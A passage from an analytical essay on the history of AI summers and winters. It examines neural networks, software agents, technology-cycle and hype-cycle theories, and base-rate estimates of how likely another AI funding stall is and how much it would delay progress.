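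The revival did not last. The Bell Labs systems used convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of connection strengths at every position in an image. A five-by-five patch needs only 25 of these, whatever the size of the image, and a network that learns a shape in one corner can recognise it in another. According to Chawla and colleagues, researchers set these networks aside for methods with a firmer theoretical basis, such as support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes of examples. This second period out of favour lasted until the 2010s, when neural networks returned again.

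Neural networks made a lasting return with the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to recognise the objects in photographs. Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network called AlexNet and won by a wide margin.

| | Perceptron, late 1950s | Bell Labs digit reader, 1980s and 1990s | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | One layer of adjustable connections | Several layers, convolution, backpropagation | Eight layers, the same basic approach with refinements |
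| Data | Small sets of simple figures | Handwritten digits | Part of a collection of over 14 million labelled images |
| Computing | Purpose-built machine with 512 adjustable connections | Ordinary computers, with some work on special chips | Two graphics chips running for six days; 60 million adjustable numbers |

Between 1969 and 1986, the main thing neural networks lacked was an idea. Between the digit reader and AlexNet, the ideas changed much less than the data and computing power did. That doesn't necessarily mean the networks had been good enough all along and only needed bigger machines.

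The contest itself is evidence that plentiful data and computing did not make every method good. All the entrants had the same labelled images, and any of them could have used graphics chips, which were a cheap way to do many calculations at once. Some programs still lost despite using specialised algorithms that people had refined for years. Speech recognition provides similar evidence, since the older statistical systems gained little from extra data. The 2012 revival required both a network design that kept improving as data and computing grew and the data and computing themselves.

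Neural networks also needed people who had kept working on them, as small groups did under Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano. Hinton had left Carnegie Mellon partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in missile defence, and he then helped to make Canada a centre of neural network research. If a few of these people had moved to support vector machines, someone else would probably still have tried large networks, but perhaps several years later. A forecaster in 1995 could have plotted the growth of computing power, but would have found it much harder to predict who would still be interested in neural networks when there was enough of it.

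### Software agents and the Semantic Web

Agents gained support again after Nwana's retraction. In 2001 James Hendler, Ora Lassila and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, described a Semantic Web whose pages would carry their meaning in a form that programs could use. A person understands "open Tuesdays 2–5" on a dentist's page. For programs, the Semantic Web would add a formal statement linking the dentist, the relation "opens at" and the time. An ontology, or formal vocabulary, would add that dentists are a kind of health-care provider. An agent could then combine statements from many sites and arrange an appointment.

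The plan required an enormous number of people to annotate their pages and agree on what the terms meant. The logic also suited ordinary business poorly. If a shop's database lists no Sunday hours, most software will conclude that the shop is closed on Sundays. An agent that relied on OWL, the main language for ontologies, could not conclude this, because OWL treats a missing fact as unknown. Nor could it assume that two different names meant two different things. These rules are sensible for the web, where no page is complete, but they made OWL hard to use alongside existing databases.

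Parts of the plan did become standard. Website owners add simple markup from a shared vocabulary called schema.org, which helps search engines interpret their pages. Google and other companies keep large stores of linked facts about people, places and things, called knowledge graphs, and use them to fill the summary panels beside search results. Nobody expects them to produce independent agents. This outcome fits the fifth phase better than FIPA does, because the modest version of the plan spread after the ambitious one had faltered.

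Agents then returned, this time built around language models, which can read "open Tuesdays 2–5" without anyone annotating the page. Petrova and colleagues describe the history as a shift in where people put the work of handling meaning. FIPA put it in the platform on which the agents ran, the Semantic Web put it in the data, and developers now leave it to the trained model. New protocols therefore do less. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, published in November 2024, connects a model to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol of April 2025 lets agents find each other and communicate. As in 1997, companies are writing standards early in a boom. This time the agents can already do useful work, which is a reason to expect the standards to fare better, though it is too soon to know.

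In a May 2026 revision, Petrova and colleagues also counted publications. Per 100,000 works in computer science, phrases connected with FIPA's language peaked at 43.6 in 2003, and "semantic web service" peaked at 142.5 in 2008. "Agentic AI" reached 272.7 in 2025 and 806.6 in the first five months of 2026. The timing of these figures is more informative than their size, because "agentic AI" is a broad, fashionable label that an author can attach to almost anything, while "agent communication language" is a narrow technical term.

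A different search makes the rebirth look much less dramatic. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen found 16,700 Google Scholar results for "software agents" from 2005 to 2009 and 13,700 from 2020 to 2024, a fall of only 18%. Google Scholar's counts are rough, and some of those papers merely mention agents. But research under the old name seems to have continued at a fairly steady rate even after most people had forgotten about it. After 2022, public attention and money returned, and a much better method arrived.

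### A technology cycle without a stall

In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), the business scholars Anderson and Tushman proposed that technologies develop in a cycle that begins with a breakthrough. Rival versions then compete in an "era of ferment" until one becomes the dominant design, the form that the market accepts as standard. Gradual improvement follows until another breakthrough restarts the cycle. They tested this on the American cement, glass and minicomputer industries, with cement records going back to 1888.

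Where patents were not a significant factor, a breakthrough generally led to a single standard, and sales peaked only after that standard emerged. The original version of a breakthrough never became the dominant design, and dominant designs lagged behind the best technology available. Most technical progress came during the eras of ferment. Davies teaches in *Technology & Strategy*, a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that a dominant design may be neither innovative nor better than the alternatives.

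This cycle has no phase of disappointment. Firms settle on a standard because competition has weeded out the alternatives, not because funding has fallen. The cycle fits speech recognition quite well, and it fits neural networks after 2012 better than the four-phase pattern does. AlexNet was the breakthrough, but its design did not become the standard. The transformer, a later kind of network, became the usual choice for language and then spread to other tasks.

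Anderson and Tushman also expected the rivalry, which they called the era of ferment, to last longer when a breakthrough makes existing skills obsolete. Neural networks did this to the skills of researchers who had spent years designing rules for finding edges and shapes in images, and statistical speech recognition did it to the skills of linguists.

The comparison has limits. Three industries are a small sample, and all of them sold products whose performance buyers could judge, whereas much of AI's history took place in laboratories with no customers. Murmann and Frenken (2006) reviewed later research and concluded that several conceptual and empirical problems had to be settled before researchers could establish what dominant designs cause. The cycle also doesn't include rebirth. A glassmaker who adopts a new process has no reason to care whether somebody tried it forty years earlier,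 so an event that a historian of ideas would call a revival can be an ordinary breakthrough to the industry.

### Ideas that did not return

The case for a sixth phase relies heavily on neural networks. Other stalled methods had different fates.

| Method | Later use as an ordinary tool | Has the method returned? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Cheque reading in the 1990s | Yes, with more layers and better training |
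| Expert systems | Business logic, network security | No; rules stayed in use without a second boom |
| Lisp machines | None of note | No |
| FIPA agents | Some industrial platforms | The aim returned, with a different method |
| Semantic Web | schema.org, knowledge graphs | The aim returned, mostly with a different method |
| Artificial life | Some ideas passed into systems biology | No |

Artificial life was an attempt in the late 1980s and 1990s to study living processes by building them in software. In the best-known system, Tom Ray's Tierra, self-copying programs mutated and competed for processor time and memory. As late as 1996, the philosopher Andy Clark listed artificial life, broadly defined, as one of the three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic AI and neural networks. It then faded as a unified field, as cybernetics had decades earlier.

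These six methods are not a random sample, and the true share of stalled methods that return is probably lower than the table suggests. Historians write about neural networks because they came back, but they are unlikely to have written about a method that stalled in 1975 and never returned. Nobody has a list of every approach that AI researchers abandoned, so the share that returned is unknown. Supporters of a stalled method can also always say that it has not returned yet. Neural networks looked finished in the late 1970s, and a supporter of artificial life can argue that it is in the same position now. A prediction that a stalled idea will return needs a date, as does a prediction that progress will stall, because without one it can't be shown to be wrong.

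Judging whether a stalled idea has returned also requires defining the idea. Companies again sell processors designed for AI, as they did with Lisp machines, but only the demand for such hardware has returned, not the design. Lisp machines were built for symbolic programs, while today's chips speed up the multiplications in neural networks, so knowing how to design one would have given an engineer little help in designing the other.

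Neural networks pass this test more easily. AlexNet computed weighted sums and learned the weights from examples, as the Perceptron did, and Hinton, one of its three designers, had been training networks in the 1980s. AlexNet did not use Rosenblatt's training rule, and he could not have built it from his published work, but the line of descent is continuous. Language-model agents descend mainly from neural networks and owe little to FIPA's formal logic. They share the older agents' purpose of running errands for a user. People will keep wanting that whatever happens to a particular technique, so if a returning purpose counts as rebirth, almost any stalled project will eventually qualify.

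## Does AI history repeat in a cycle?

Neural networks became popular again, artificial life did not, and expert systems stayed in use without a second boom. Whether this mixed record counts as a cycle depends on what "cycle" means. The weakest claim is that the four phases always come in the same order. A stronger claim is that each phase causes the next, so that excitement helps cause the stall. The strongest is that the sequence repeats at a regular interval.

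If the phases only repeat in the same order, someone in the middle of a boom knows what may come next, but not when, or whether it has to come at all. If each phase causes the next, sponsors might be able to prevent a stall by damping the excitement. A regular interval between stalls would be the most useful, because a forecaster could date the next one without knowing anything about AI.

### Order, cause and interval in seven episodes

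| Episode | Same order? | Did each phase cause the next? | From first success to stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Yes | Partly; cheap human translators also counted against it | 1954–1966, 12 years |
| Perceptrons | Yes | Weakly; the mathematical limit held whatever anyone promised | 1958–1969, 11 years |
| Early symbolic AI | Yes at some laboratories, doubtful for the field | Weakly; politics affected the cuts in both the US and Britain | 1956–1973, 17 years |
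| Expert systems | Yes | Largely for software; Lisp machines lost to cheaper computers | 1980–1987, 7 years |
| 1980s neural networks | Partly; a useful product came late, in 1996 | Weakly; rival methods drew researchers away | 1986 to the mid-1990s, roughly 10 years |
| Semantic Web | No; the plan came before any comparable success | Partly; the technology was complex, and industry's priorities also changed | 2001 to about 2010, 9 years |
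| Deep learning (neural networks with many layers) | So far, but without a stall | Success brought money; the rest is untested | 2012 onwards, no stall after 14 years |

Most of the episodes go through the phases in the expected order. This is an easy test to pass, because research can't stall before it has progressed, and people can't be disappointed in a method they never had hopes for. An episode can fail only by skipping a phase or starting with a different one. The Semantic Web fails because its inventors won support with an attractive description of what agents would do, long before anyone had agents that could do it. Japan's Fifth Generation project also began with a plan rather than a success.

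It is harder to show that each stage causes the next. The link from success to excitement is the best supported, since sponsors and journalists were usually reacting to a program that worked. The link from excitement to difficulties is much weaker. A single-layer perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or, and coverage in the *New York Times* had no bearing on that limit. Excitement does not create such difficulties, though it can attract funding for bigger projects that run into them sooner.

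If excitement causes stalls, heavily promoted methods should stall more often than those that get little publicity. IBM's work on speech recognition, which got little publicity, fits this prediction, but the relational database boom does not. Two cases are too few to settle the question. A proper comparison would need many technologies, including ones that historians of AI have had no reason to study.

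The seven episodes began at irregular intervals of 2, 2, 22, 6, 15 and 11 years. The six that ended took between 7 and 17 years to go from first success to stall, though these figures depend on which success is counted as the first. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (Andreu Perez, Deligianni and colleagues, 2018) dates companies' adoption of expert systems to 1980–1987. But Stanford researchers had built the expert system MYCIN in the 1970s, and starting the episode there would make it much longer.

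### One cycle or many

Historians who look at the whole field usually count two completed cycles, ending in the winters of the 1970s and the late 1980s, and a third still running. The table above counts cycles by method instead and lists seven, three of them for neural networks. If Haigh's doubts about the first winter are right, the whole field has completed only one cycle, which is too few to show a repeating pattern.

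The two ways of counting can also give different results for a single year, such as 1988, when one method was stalling while another was attracting excitement. By then the market for Lisp machines had collapsed, and the expert-system business was heading the same way. But that year, according to Chauvet, the researcher Paul Smolensky wrote that recent meetings of the Cognitive Science Society had begun to look like "connectionist pep rallies". Connectionists used neural networks to model the mind.

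Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe AI as a changing portfolio of techniques, each with its own rise and fall, so the field's history is the sum of many overlapping curves. This account is more realistic than a single wave, but it is hard to refute because enough overlapping curves can reproduce any history.

If interest in one AI method falls from 80 to 20 while interest in another rises from 20 to 80, total interest is still 100. A winter across the whole field requires several methods to decline together. This would be rare if methods rose and fell independently, so a general winter suggests that they had something in common, such as a sponsor or a label that had lost its appeal. In the late 1980s, DARPA and large companies were funding several kinds of AI at once, and they cut back on much of it within a few years. That winter may therefore reflect how people funded AI more than the natural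 life of any method.

### Chauvet's thirty-year rhythm

Chauvet makes the strongest claim, that the cycle repeats at regular intervals. He finds that waves of criticism peaked around 1958, 1988 and 2018, each provoked by dramatic successes, and says that a form of AI winter generally follows.

The critics at each peak had different concerns. For the first, Chauvet relies mainly on Dreyfus, who denied that people and computers process information in the same way. For 1988, Chauvet cites Dreyfus and his brother, as well as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks could not account for the structure of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that this follows if the mind combines symbols, but that nothing about a neural network guarantees it. For 2018, Chauvet cites Gary Marcus, who listed ten problems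 with deep learning, including its need for huge amounts of data and its inability to distinguish causes from correlations.

Chauvet dates the first peak to Dreyfus's "stern 1958 conclusion", but RAND issued Dreyfus's paper in December 1965. 1958 is closer to the date of the programs Dreyfus was criticising. With the correct date, the intervals between peaks are 23 and 30 years. Chauvet could have used Bar-Hillel's 1960 attack on machine translation instead, which would give intervals of 28 and 30 years. But if that attack counts as a peak, it is hard to see why *Perceptrons* in 1969 and the Lighthill report in 1973 do not. Chauvet discusses both, and he credits *Perceptrons* with killing off Rosenblatt's idea.

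Equal intervals are also easy to find when there are many critiques to choose from. If the first and last critiques are sixty years apart and another falls at a random date between them, the chance that it lands within five years of the midpoint is 10 in 60, or about 17%. With four critiques at random dates between them, the chance that at least one lands there is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52%. AI has had far more than four serious critiques since the 1950s, so three roughly evenly spaced dates are very little evidence of a rhythm.

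Even if the cycle were real, it would be a cycle in a philosophical debate. Chauvet says that the growth of computing power was "definitely non-cyclic", and that researchers made theoretical advances during the winters that contributed to the next successes. Each round of criticism was therefore aimed at more capable machines than the last. The debate also shifted from whether machines think as people do to how cognitive science should study the mind, and by 2018 increasingly to ethics and the effects on society.

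No winter has followed the 2018 peak so far. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and the boom continues. Some of the objections from 2018 have also weakened. Hector Levesque had proposed testing machines on sentences such as "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was so small", and asking whether the trophy or the suitcase was small. Answering requires some everyday knowledge about containers, and today's language models usually answer correctly. Other objections remain stronger, such as the difficulty of explaining why a network gave a particular answer. Chauvet also suggested that systems modelled more closely on the brain might replace deep learning in a fourth round, but this has not happened.

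Chauvet's rhythm is not much help in predicting the next winter if the delay after a peak can be anything from nothing to fifteen years. The first winter set in around 1973, fifteen years after his first peak, but the second was already beginning at his second peak. A defender of the rhythm could say that it is too early to judge, because another fifteen-year delay would put the next winter in 2033.

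### Sixteen drawings of summers and winters

Many histories of AI include a drawing of a line that rises in "summers" and falls in "winters". Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected sixteen of these drawings from papers, blogs and presentations and rescaled each so that its highest point was +10 and its lowest −10. They treated the result as a kind of temperature. On this scale, 1995 to 2010 counts as a winter.

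Stretching every drawing to the same range removes the differences in depth between winters. If one author draws a fall from 100 to 10 around 1990 and another draws a dip from 100 to 80, both winters score −10, even though the authors disagree about whether anything serious happened.

A more basic limitation is that the combined curve measures what authors believe about AI's history. People who draw such curves have usually read earlier histories, so the sixteen drawings may represent far fewer than sixteen independent judgments. These people can also repeat mistakes from those histories. One of the drawings is by Toosi and colleagues, who wrongly describe the ALPAC report as an attack mostly on neural networks.

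Pitkäranta and Hyvönen point out that research on the Semantic Web flourished between 2000 and 2010, yet none of the sixteen drawings marks it, or software agents, as a boom. The usual picture also omits a wave of successful applications that, according to Andreu Perez and colleagues, began in the 1990s and went beyond what expert systems had achieved. Engineers used fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the train is going fast" can be partly true, to control trains, air conditioners and power-plant reactors.

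The drawings match Haigh's attendance figures for AI conferences, so they may be a fair record of how popular AI was at the time. But they are a poor guide to what AI could do, since Deep Blue won its match in the middle of this winter.

### The two curves behind the hype cycle

AI's ups and downs might be an example of what happens to technologies in general. The best-known account is the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, introduced in 1995. In its five stages, a breakthrough attracts attention, expectations rise to a peak, disappointment follows in a "trough of disillusionment", people gradually learn what the technology is good for, and it becomes an ordinary productive tool. The last two stages resemble standardisation.

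Pitkäranta and Hyvönen explain that the hype cycle combines two older curves. One is a bell-shaped curve of excitement, which rises as people copy each other's enthusiasm and falls as they discover the technology's limits. The other is an S-curve of maturity, in which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits. Adding the two curves gives the hype cycle's familiar shape.

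| Year | Excitement | Maturity, slow progress | Total | Maturity, fast progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 80 | 5 | 85 | 40 | 120 |
| 5 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 95 | 125 |
| 7 | 5 | 50 | 55 | 120 | 125 |
| 9 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 125 | 125 |

With slow progress, the total peaks in year 3, drops by almost half and then recovers. With fast progress there is no trough, although excitement rises and falls in the same way. If the technology never matured, the total would fall and stay down. A trough therefore appears when excitement fades before the technology is good enough to make up for it. Predicting a trough requires knowing how fast the technology will improve, which the hype cycle does not provide.

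Adding excitement and maturity together is also odd, because they have no common unit. The hype cycle ends on a plateau, so it is not really a cycle. Even if every technology followed it perfectly, that would give no reason to expect a second boom and bust.

Researchers who tested the model against data have mostly been unimpressed. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They compared Gartner's assessments with the number of news articles and internet searches for three of these: tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and advised the company to base it on a mathematical model, so that analysts could calculate a technology's position in the cycle.

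Steinert returned to the subject with Dedehayir in *The hype cycle model* (2016). They looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. They suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop, and possibly dropping the hype cycle itself.

Some evidence supports the other side. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which reportedly went through all five stages. That sample is much larger, but its value depends on how the technologies were selected. If they came from Gartner's charts, for instance, analysts had already chosen them as the kind of technology that attracts hype. The 151 did not include generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images.

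*A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) reports that researchers had had little success in verifying the cycle, then offers support from publications about organic light-emitting diodes, which are used in some screens. The publications match the cycle only qualitatively, and the diodes are the only example shown of the many reportedly tested.

Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2018) complained in *Hype Cycle Dynamics* that researchers had often described the hype cycle's overall shape but paid very little attention to the individual behaviour behind it. *Modeling Hype* tries to explain the shape with a simulation of that behaviour. In the simulation, people raise their expectations when a technology seems to perform well, and the media amplify this. Adoption brings in money for further development, but development yields less and less as the technology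 nears its limit. In preliminary runs, expectations overshot as the hype cycle describes.

Such a simulation shows that feedback could produce a hype cycle, but not that it ever has. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argued in 2026 that social dynamics alone can generate the whole hype curve, including the recovery. If they are right, expectations can recover even if the technology has not improved, and a forecaster cannot infer progress from either the fall or the rise.

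### Perez on investment booms

The economist Carlota Perez described cycles on a much larger scale in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She identified five technological revolutions and dated their starts to 1771 (mechanised cotton mills), 1829 (steam railways), 1875 (cheap steel), 1908 (mass-produced cars) and 1971 (the microprocessor).

In her account, the early profits from a new technology attract investors, who eventually put in more than the businesses can earn back. Share prices rise out of line with profits and then crash. The infrastructure that investors paid for remains, as the railways did after many people lost money in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s. After the crash, governments write new rules, established firms take over from speculators, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy over a longer, calmer period.

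Perez's theory explains the causes better than the hype cycle does, because it shows why excitement should lead to a crash and why the technology survives. It also separates a funding stall from a capability stall, since a railway can carry as many passengers after its shareholders lose their money as it did before. The theory is less useful for predicting timing, because her five starting dates are unevenly spaced, at intervals of 58, 46, 33 and 63 years.

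Critics of such "long wave" theories doubt that the waves exist. In 1984, after Perez's first papers on the subject but before her book, Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak argued that a long wave theory has to explain what causes the waves, why they last as long as they do, how they affect the whole economy and why they recur. They did not think the existing theories had done this. Five cases are also very few, and a historian who chooses their dates afterwards has a lot of freedom to make them fit the theory.

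Recent history shows how much freedom Perez's scheme allows in dating a turning point. The crash of internet shares in 2000 looked like the turning point of the latest revolution, and a calmer period should have followed. The financial crisis of 2008 came instead, and Perez then argued that the two crashes were parts of one event. She may be right, but a theory that can stretch a turning point over eight years is hard to prove wrong.

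The commercial history of AI, from the first expert-system companies to ChatGPT, falls within a single technological revolution, which Perez dates from 1971. Whatever her theory implies about investors, it therefore gives no reason to expect several AI winters during that revolution.

### Technologies without a famous trough

Writers who want to illustrate a hype cycle naturally choose technologies that crashed and recovered. They tend to leave out technologies that improved steadily, because those make dull stories, and technologies that disappeared after a bad year, because few people are left to write about them. Their examples would therefore fit the curve even if most technologies did not.

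*The Economist* tried to correct for this in August 2024 by tracing breakthrough technologies over time. It estimated that perhaps a fifth go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough of despondency never recover. If both estimates describe the same group, then out of 100 technologies, about 50 would never fall into the trough, 30 would fall into it and not recover, and 20 would fall into it and recover. A book of case studies could easily include only the 20 that recovered.

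In 2016, Michael Mullany analyzed Gartner's hype cycle charts since 2000 and found that few of the technologies on them had gone through an identifiable hype cycle. He also found that most of the important technologies of the period had not appeared on the charts early in their adoption.

The seven AI episodes are also a biased sample, because historians remember most of them for a boom followed by a disappointment. Constraint satisfaction, for example, is missing because it went into industrial software without a well-known crash and so rarely appears in accounts of AI summers and winters. Most episodes chosen this way would show the phases in the expected order even if AI methods in general did not.

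## What a past pattern can add to a timeline forecast

A small and biased set of episodes can still help a forecaster, depending on what she wants to know. An investor may ask whether AI funding will fall, and a research manager may ask whether capability will stall. Someone preparing for machines that can do most human jobs needs a timeline forecast, an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

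The four-phase pattern is most useful for forecasting funding, because historians define AI winters by levels of funding and interest. It is less useful for forecasting capability, which has sometimes kept improving while funding was low. It is least useful for forecasting when a machine will be able to do everything people can, because no boom has yet produced one.

A widespread expectation of human-level AI may have failed only once. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failure, and the boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems. This casts doubt, at least for human-level AI, on an argument he had encountered: that today's projections are probably too optimistic because people have repeatedly over-hyped AI.

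### Kahneman's case for the outside view

The best argument for using the record at all comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox's own guess had been as optimistic as the rest, but he said that about 40% of those teams had never finished and that the others had all taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

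According to the earlier account reprinted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, everyone at the meeting had professional expertise in forecasting and nobody disputed that the comparison was relevant, but they stopped discussing it. The team finished eight years later, and no school ever used the book.

The team had taken what Kahneman calls the inside view. They knew how many chapters they had to write and extrapolated from how long the first two had taken. But the first chapters were the easiest. Bar-Hillel explained the bad forecasts in machine translation the same way. The team also made no allowance for divorces, illnesses and trouble with officials. Each of these was too unlikely to plan for, but something of the kind was almost bound to happen. The team could not have listed such problems in advance, just as an AI researcher in 1957 could not have listed the difficulties ahead. The outside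 view allows for such problems anyway, because earlier teams had them too.

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, agreed that the outside view is useful but thought Kahneman and Lovallo had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. Patrick Winston's remark about being locked into exaggeration suggests that some of this happened in AI. A forecaster who takes the outside view doesn't need to work out which promises were honest, because she looks only at how they turned out.

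Planners have turned forecasting from past cases into a formal method. They choose a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar to the present one, and estimate the likely cost from their results. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005, and describes its first use on a real project, a planned tram line in Edinburgh. An AI forecaster has only two past AI winters to use as a reference class, whereas transport planners have decades of cost data.

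Kahneman says the accuracy of Fox's figures was surely a fluke, and he does not offer his textbook as proof. In his view, the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly chosen". He treats that answer as a baseline, which the forecaster should then adjust for what she knows about the particular case.

### Two stalls in two booms

A simple way to get a baseline from so short a record is Laplace's rule of succession. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only the number of days on which it has risen so far. Two AI booms have ended, both in a funding stall by the usual count. The raw frequency is 100%, which would make a third stall certain on the strength of two cases. Laplace's rule avoids this by adding one imaginary stall and one imaginary non-stall to the record:

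chance that the next boom stalls = (stalls + 1) / (booms + 2) = (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 3/4

This assumes that each boom has the same unknown chance of stalling, that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, and that one boom's result does not affect another's. None of these assumptions is obviously true. For instance, some of the same sponsors paid for both early booms and remembered the first when they judged the second.

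Even if the assumptions hold, the estimate is very uncertain. After two stalls in two booms, the probability that the true chance of a stall is below *x* is *x*³, so the middle 90% of the range runs from about 0.37 to 0.98 (the cube roots of 0.05 and 0.95). Two cases make a very low chance of a stall implausible but establish little else.

If Haigh is right that there was no general winter in the 1970s, the years from 1956 to 1987 were one long boom that ended in one stall. Laplace's rule then gives 2/3, with a 90% range of 0.22 to 0.97. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, which gives this count some support. Nilsson calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and says that the promise of applications sustained overall funding despite the Lighthill report.

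### The risk per year

A chance of 3/4 does not include timing, so a forecaster can estimate a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens if it has not happened yet. For funding stalls, this means counting the years in which AI was booming and a stall could have begun.

| Boom | Years | Ended in a stall? |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1974 | 18 | Yes |
| 1980–1987 | 7 | Yes |
| 2012–2026 | 14 | Not so far |
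| Total | 39 | 2 stalls |

Two stalls in 39 years is a rate of about 5% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one stall in the next five years is 1 − (1 − 2/39)⁵, or 23%. If the first winter doesn't count as a stall, the boom years are 1956 to 1987 and 2012 to 2026. One stall in those 45 years gives a five-year chance of just over 10%.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every year of every boom. It could easily be higher late in a boom, when investors have spent more and have waited longer for a return. The result also depends on how the booms are dated. If the present one began with ChatGPT in 2022, there are only 29 boom years, and the five-year chance rises to 30%. The largest uncertainty comes from having just two events. A standard 90% interval for the yearly rate, converted to a five-year chance, runs from about 4% to 55%.

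The current boom has gone 14 years without a stall, but this is only weak evidence that its risk of stalling is lower than that of the two earlier booms. Counting only boom years, those two had two stalls in 25 years, or 8% a year. A boom with that yearly risk would still have a 31% chance of lasting 14 years.

### A forecast of 5%

In spring 2023, a forecaster who worked on AI governance put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5%, but said the number was not very robust. At the historical rate of 2 stalls in 39 years, the chance over about seven years would be 31%. At a rate of 1 stall in 45 years, it would be 15%.

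Part of the gap comes from the definition, since the forecaster counted only drops of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. It is unclear whether the 1970s cuts would qualify.

The rest comes from details of the present case. The forecaster blamed the earlier winters mainly on a failure to produce impressive results, and thought that language models already had eager users and were getting cheaper to run. The forecaster also pointed to self-driving cars, which had clearly disappointed people, though investment in them did not seem to have fallen much. Companies in the field raised over $12 billion in 2021. If so, a technology can go through the excitement and the difficulties without a funding stall, but the forecaster had not found good data on this.

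Kahneman recommends adjusting a baseline in this way. Moving from 31% to 5% requires evidence that is between eight and nine times as likely if no winter is coming as if one is. A product's early popularity is probably not such strong evidence, since expert systems were popular in 1984. Starting from 15%, the evidence needs to be only a little over three times as likely, which is more plausible. A reasonable person could therefore accept something near 5% for a severe winter, especially if she doubts the first winter, but 5% looks low for a funding stall of any kind.

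### How much a stall would delay AI

The traditional dates for the two winters are 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993, six years each. If there is a 23% chance of another six-year stall, the expected delay is 0.23 × 6, or about 1.4 years.

This figure depends on several assumptions:

- the funding stall stops all progress in capability for the whole six years
- progress then resumes at its old speed
- the stall comes before AI reaches the level in question
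- no stall begins after the next five years

Assuming that progress stops completely is very pessimistic, since chess programs and speech recognition improved through the second AI winter. If progress continued at half speed, the expected delay would be 0.7 years. If AI reached the level being forecast before the money ran out, there would be no delay.

Other assumptions may make the estimated delay too short. Six years is the length of a funding stall, and research can be stuck for longer. Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* in 1969 and the article that popularised backpropagation in 1986. A 23% chance of a 17-year stall would add 3.9 years on average. Stalls that begin after 2031 would add more.

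The average also combines two very different outcomes, a 77% chance of no delay and a 23% chance of a long one. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next twenty years, which gives it a 50% chance of arriving within ten. Allowing for the risk of a stall lowers that chance to 43%. The adjustment is worth including, but it is too small to settle the disagreement between people who expect human-level AI in five years and people who expect it in fifty. The predicted dates in the forecasts that Armstrong and colleagues analysed had a standard deviation of 26 years, even excluding dates after 2100.

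### Why old stalls are weak evidence about new methods

Someone could object that the delay is the wrong thing to calculate. Every earlier method proved inadequate, so perhaps today's neural networks will too, and human-level AI will require an idea that nobody has had yet.

The stalls of the 1970s and 1980s do little to show whether the neural networks of 2026 need only more computing power, data and refinement, or whether at least one more major idea is missing. We would expect those stalls in either case, because single-layer perceptrons could not compute exclusive-or and expert systems had no common sense.

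Suppose the historical record had an 80% chance of turning out as it did if present methods are sufficient, and a 90% chance if they are not. Someone who began undecided should then put the probability that present methods are insufficient at 0.9 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 53%. These inputs are illustrative, but any two similar numbers will change the estimate only slightly. To change it much more, a forecaster has to study what present systems fail at and whether those failures shrink as the systems grow.

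Attempts at powered flight kept failing until the month one succeeded. In 1894 Hiram Maxim's huge steam-driven machine broke free of its guard rails and was wrecked. Samuel Langley's piloted aircraft fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on 8 December. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew. Someone who predicted failure each time would almost always have been right, but would have had no warning that the Wrights were about to succeed.

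Attempts at powered flight and perpetual motion had all failed before 1903, and perpetual motion machines still fail. The number of failures didn't help distinguish the two projects, but people who understood the reasons for the failures could tell them apart. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, whereas flight needed a light enough engine and a way to control the aircraft.

### Whether the pattern would survive a different history

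Armstrong and colleagues proposed a test for predictions that extend a historical pattern without explaining it. In their counterfactual resiliency check, the forecaster imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the pattern would still have held. If small accidents would have broken the pattern, the forecaster has little reason to expect it to continue.

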